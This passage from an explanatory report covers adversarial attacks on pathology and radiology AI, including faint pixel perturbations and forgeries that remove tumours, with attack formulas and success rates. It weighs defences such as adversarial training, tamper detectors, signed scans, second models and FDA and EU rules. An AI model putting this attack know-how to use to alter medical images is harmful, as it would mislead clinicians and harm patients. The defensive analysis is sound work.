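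None of the experiments described earlier directly compared recording an assessment before seeing the AI output with recording it afterward, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Recording first saves no reading time, and a pathologist in a hurry will want to open the output early. Protecting reading time might help, but Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier studies of time pressure had conflicting results, with some finding more reliance on automation and others less.

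### Showing how sure the model is

The software in the larynx study displayed a confidence score beside each diagnosis. The model gave a probability to each of the four possible diagnoses, and the score was the difference between the two highest. Probabilities of 0.48 for high-grade dysplasia and 0.42 for carcinoma would give 0.06, a sign that the model could easily have chosen carcinoma instead. Probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05 would give 0.85.

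The less experienced pathologists ignored the low scores on the carcinomas that the model missed, although everyone had received a written guide and a video-call tutorial. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* concludes that such instructions aren't enough for these pathologists and suggests a pop-up alert. The study didn't test one, and people may learn to click through frequent alerts.

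Software could instead withhold the diagnosis when confidence is low. Judging by the larynx results, this would do little harm, because low-confidence outputs barely improved the pathologists' agreement with the experts.

In 12 of the 15 readings in which a pathologist overruled a correct carcinoma output, the score was high. Teaching pathologists to trust high scores might prevent some of those misses, but it would also make them more likely to accept a false negative with a high score. The software calculates the score from the same probabilities that an attack alters, so a high score is no evidence that the image is genuine. A low score is still a useful warning of an ordinary error.

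### Heatmaps and other explanations

A heatmap should help a pathologist judge whether the model responded to the right tissue. In *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2021), six radiologists rated maps of the pixels that most influenced a model, from 0 (useless) to 5 (pointing clearly to the disease). They rated 100 images of each scan type. Maps from ordinary models averaged 0.57 for X-rays, 0.49 for MRI and 0.47 for CT. Maps from models trained to resist attacks averaged 2.69, 2.17 and 2.50, which is much better but still middling. Pathology products may draw heatmaps by other methods, so these ratings may not carry over.

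Better explanations don't necessarily make people more critical of AI outputs. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* cites a mammography study in which adding explanations didn't reduce over-reliance. Pathologists in the liver and larynx experiments also followed wrong outputs, even though they had heatmaps.

Attacks can also change the heatmap. As Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues strengthened the attack on their convolutional network, the highlighted area spread over larger and possibly irrelevant parts of the image, which a pathologist might notice. The transformer's map did not visibly change, so a normal-looking map may accompany a wrong answer. If the software doesn't flag a slide, there may be no map to inspect.

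### Practising on known errors

A laboratory could add archived slides with known diagnoses to the worklist, attach wrong AI outputs to them, and tell the pathologist afterwards. If one in every 500 slides were such a case, a pathologist who reads 50 slides a day would see one about every two weeks, instead of once in several years.

One slide in 500 is probably too few to correct the tendency to miss rare targets. The cytologists described earlier missed many abnormal cells even when 2% of the images were abnormal, which is ten times that rate. The practice would be more useful for feedback and measurement, though the measurement would be rough for any one person. A pathologist who accepts five of 20 wrong outputs might have a true acceptance rate anywhere from about 10% to 50%, so a department would learn more by pooling everyone's results.

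Some evidence suggests that people learn the features of altered images just by seeing them. One radiologist in the study by Zhou and colleagues recognised genuine mammograms far more often in the round where half the images were fake than in the round without fakes. However, the two rounds used different images, and no clinic would tolerate that many fakes.

The laboratory would have to keep test cases out of patients' records and pay for the reading time. A pathologist who comes to expect wrong outputs may also reject correct ones more often.

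### Training

Zhou and colleagues gave their radiologists a training session that helped some of them and not others. It lasted only 19 to 32 minutes, with no explanation and nobody to ask, so it was a weak test of what a proper course could do.

Results varied most for the more dangerous forgeries, images from which software had removed a cancer. One radiologist's detection rate for these rose from 34% to 59% and another's from 68% to 84%, but the least experienced radiologist's fell from 50% to 22%. A fourth improved from 53% to 72% on inserted cancers but fell from 39% to 32% on removed ones. Each round contained fewer than 40 images with a removed cancer, so these percentages are approximate.

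Zhou and colleagues thought that extra false alarms would be acceptable in exchange for catching more forgeries. But at the same false-alarm rate in a hospital, the radiologist who became worse at recognising genuine mammograms would send about half the workload for further checks.

Training can't teach pathologists to see a perturbation that is too faint to be visible, but it could help them keep reading the tissue themselves, whatever the AI's output. Radiology societies in North America run courses that cover how models can bias a reader's judgement. France introduced a mandatory AI course in 2023, but as of 2025 it did not cover over-reliance, according to *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*. That study could not show that training works, because that would require following pathologists for years.

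Warnings alone seem to offer weak protection. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, describes a chest X-ray experiment in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice even after the researchers had told them the system was unreliable. Another review, *Digital pathology and artificial intelligence in breast and gynecologic oncology*, recommends a fact sheet for each model that lists its intended uses, training data, known limitations and when a laboratory should stop using it. The model's test results under adversarial attack would belong on this sheet, but a pathologist would still have to remember them while reading slides.

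### Tracking how often pathologists overrule the model

*Harnessing artificial intelligence for prostate cancer management* calls for continuous monitoring of laboratories that use AI, including how pathologists handle its results, much as regulators monitor new drugs after they go on sale. Laboratories have little to compare their own figures with. For instance, Saraf and colleagues tested their prostate model on its own, so their study doesn't show how often pathologists would accept, change or reject its outputs.

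The overall rate at which pathologists overrule the model may be a poor measure of how well they check it. The eight pathologists in the larynx study disagreed with the model about equally often, but they differed in which dangerous outputs they accepted. A laboratory would learn more by checking whether later stains or a colleague's opinion supported each overruling. It would also need to check a sample of the outputs that pathologists accepted.

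A sudden change in how often pathologists overrule the model could still reveal a fault or an attack that affects many slides. If they overrule it on about 50 of 1,000 slides a week, chance alone would usually move that figure by about seven in either direction, so a week with 80 would deserve an investigation. A single altered slide would add at most one to the count, and nothing if the pathologist accepted the output.

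### Training the model on attacked images

The most direct protection for a model is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model while they train it. The attack formula given earlier looks for the change d that makes the model most wrong. Adversarial training places that search inside the usual training goal:

choose f to minimise the average, over all training images, of [ max L( f(x + d), y ) over all d with ‖d‖ ≤ ε ]

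In adversarial training, the developer repeatedly finds the small changes to training images that cause the most errors in the current model, then trains it on the changed images with their correct labels. This makes the model less sensitive to patterns that a tiny change can disturb.

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues measured the effect on AUROC:

| Task and model | Ordinary images, before and after adversarial training | Strongest of the three faint attacks, before and after |
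|---|---|---|
| Kidney cancer, convolutional network | 0.960, then 0.954 | 0.429, then 0.932 |
| Kidney cancer, transformer | 0.958, then 0.938 | 0.827, then 0.906 |
| Stomach cancer, convolutional network | 0.782, then 0.754 | 0.000, then 0.595 |

The gain in the first row is impressive, and the drop in performance on ordinary images is smaller than the usual variation between repeated runs (about 0.009). The stomach cancer model gained even more, but its score of 0.595 is still not far above guessing. For the kidney transformer, the training slightly worsened results under the weakest attack, from 0.944 to 0.932, and helped only against the two stronger ones.

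The protection also fades against attacks unlike those used in training. A much stronger attack, of about 26 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, changed the label on 72% of tiles for the trained convolutional network and 64% for the untrained one. An attack that removes fine detail instead of adding noise did at least as much damage to the trained network as to the untrained one. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues conclude that the method requires precise knowledge of the attack and isn't a universal remedy.

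Hardening a model reduces its accuracy more when the training set is small. Han and colleagues found a clear drop with limited sets of knee MRI and lung CT images, and a smaller one with 191,027 chest X-rays. They removed the remaining loss by giving the network separate internal scaling for ordinary and attacked images. When Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues tried this on slides, it gave no extra protection. Even with the large X-ray set, the hardened models did worse on pneumonia, which appeared in 2.4% of images. Accuracy on rare cancers might fall in a similar way.

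Because attacks are rare, any loss of performance on ordinary images matters. In the stomach cancer results, adversarial training lowered AUROC by 0.028 on ordinary images and raised it by 0.595 on attacked ones, so it would improve average performance only if attackers altered more than about one image in 22. AUROC doesn't average this neatly, but attacks are almost certainly far rarer than that. A developer with such a model would have to justify the training as protection against a rare disaster, or by side benefits such as clearer heatmaps.

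### Detecting altered images

A separate program can look for signs of tampering before the diagnostic model runs. In *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023) trained five such detectors on ordinary and altered cancer images. The alterations changed pixels by up to 0.004 of full brightness, about one step on the 0 to 255 scale. The best detector told ordinary and altered images apart with 100% accuracy on CT scans and mammograms and 90% on brain MRI. The weakest was 67% accurate on mammograms.

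Joel and colleagues then compared detection with adversarial training on test sets in which half the images were perturbed. The figures show how often the diagnostic model was right:

| Images | No protection | Detector | Adversarial training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT | 50.6% | 75.6% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Mammograms | 50.2% | 76.4% | 66.6% | 70.4% |
| Brain MRI | 50.0% | 74.1% | 87.9% | 80.0% |

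Using both was best only for CT. The detector's figures also leave out the altered images it caught, which got no diagnosis. In a hospital, somebody would have to read those images or order a new scan, so detection works best where a pathologist is available.

The detectors often missed fainter changes. Joel and colleagues found this less worrying because faint changes also did less harm to their models, but the kidney cancer network failed under an attack less than half as strong as theirs. Missing these changes matters mainly if somebody tampers inside the software, because changes that faint wouldn't survive in a saved scan.

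False alarms could be a bigger obstacle. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of genuine slides and attackers altered one slide in 10,000, staff would investigate about 100 genuine slides for each altered one. Joel and colleagues worked with radiology images and closely related attacks, so their results don't show how well a detector would work on whole slides or against an unfamiliar method.

Filtering out suspected noise is less promising, because Wang and colleagues found that it removed image detail that pathologists need and did not reliably protect the models.

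### Sealing the scan

A hospital can also check whether anyone has changed a file, without judging what the picture shows. The scanner calculates a hash, a short code that changes completely if even one pixel changes, and signs it with a secret key. The viewer and the diagnostic model each recalculate the code before opening the file. If it doesn't match the signed code, they reject the scan, and the laboratory rescans the glass slide.

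This works equally well against a faint perturbation and a skilful forgery, so it is especially valuable when an attacker has removed a tumour and left nothing for the pathologist to notice. It would probably have exposed the penetration test by Mirsky and colleagues, who altered CT scans in transit across a hospital network.

A matching signature shows only that the file has not changed since somebody signed it. An insider who alters the image before signing or has the key could still pass the check, as could a dishonest laboratory that owns the scanner. The check would also miss any later tampering inside the software. Compression, format conversion and colour adjustment legitimately change pixels, so each of these steps must verify the old signature and issue a new one. Scanner makers, archive suppliers and AI companies would have to agree on how to do this, and older equipment might not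 support it.

### Asking a second model

If two models disagree about a slide, the laboratory can send it for a closer look. This approach depends on the models failing on different images, but Wang and colleagues found that quite different models failed together under the same alteration. Experiments by Bortsova and colleagues suggest that different training data may matter more than a different design. A laboratory that buys two products built on one foundation model may get very little protection, and the products' agreement could make a wrong output more convincing.

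Two models also disagree on ordinary slides. If each were independently wrong on 5% of slides, they would disagree on about 9.5%. Checking those slides would be a lot of extra reading for a rare threat, although many of the disagreements would expose accidental errors.

### What the rules ask of makers

The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), issued on 3 February, sets out the security information that makers should submit when seeking permission to sell a device. It covers any device with software, even one that does not connect to a network. Makers should model likely threats, assess the risks, test the device's security and explain the remaining risks to users. The security controls it covers include authentication, cryptography, event logging, and the integrity of code and data. Sealed scans would fall under the last of these.

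Most of this is advice, but a separate section of US law, 524B, requires makers of "cyber devices", broadly those with software that can connect to the internet, to have plans and procedures for handling security problems, processes that give reasonable assurance of cybersecurity, and a list of the product's software components. The list could help hospitals find products that share a weakness if makers include foundation models in it. DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026) explains that the FDA issued the February version through its route for minor changes, to match a new quality management regulation.

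The EU's AI Act explicitly covers adversarial inputs. Its robustness rule, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to exploit their weaknesses. This includes, "where appropriate", technical measures to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to make the model fail. Like the human-oversight rule, this rule doesn't yet bind makers of pathology tools.

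The phrase "where appropriate" lets a maker argue that its product needs less protection because a pathologist reads every slide. The article also allows backup plans as a way to achieve robustness, and a maker might call the pathologist the backup, though that would be a strained reading because the article refers to technical redundancy. A laboratory that perturbs its own scans to mislead an insurer's model may not count as an unauthorised third party.

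Makers must state their product's accuracy in the instructions for use, but the article does not require them to state how it performs under attack, so a hospital may have to ask for that information. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify shortcomings in these provisions and hope to inform the standards and benchmarks that will define what they require in practice.

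### Whether makers may count on the pathologist

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues think developers should ideally make pathology models resistant to attack before laboratories adopt them widely. There is a strong case for giving developers this duty whatever the pathologist does, because a developer can fix a weakness once for every customer, while each pathologist has to catch its effects slide by slide and can't catch them in a risk score at all. Green's objection that a promise of human oversight removes the pressure to fix a faulty algorithm also applies to developers.

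The reply is that no defence is complete. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues accept this themselves, writing that no AI model is fully attack-proof. Their figures give a rough idea of what each layer adds. The strongest of the faint attacks changed the convolutional network's label on about 50% of kidney tiles before adversarial training and 7% afterwards. Suppose whole slides behaved the same way, and 43% of wrong outputs ended in wrong reports, as in the liver study. Out of 100 attacked slides:

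| Protection | Wrong reports |
|---|---|
| None | 50 |
| Pathologist only | 22 |
| Adversarial training only | 7 |
| Both | 3 |

On these numbers, hardening the model prevents more wrong reports than the pathologist's check does. But an attacker who knows about the training will choose a different attack. The much stronger attack changed the hardened model's label on 72% of tiles. Against that attack, the model alone would produce 72 wrong reports out of 100, and the pathologist would reduce them to about 31.

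The two layers may not be independent, either. A pathologist who works with a hardened model sees fewer wrong outputs, so has more reason to trust the model and might accept more than 43% of the wrong outputs that remain.
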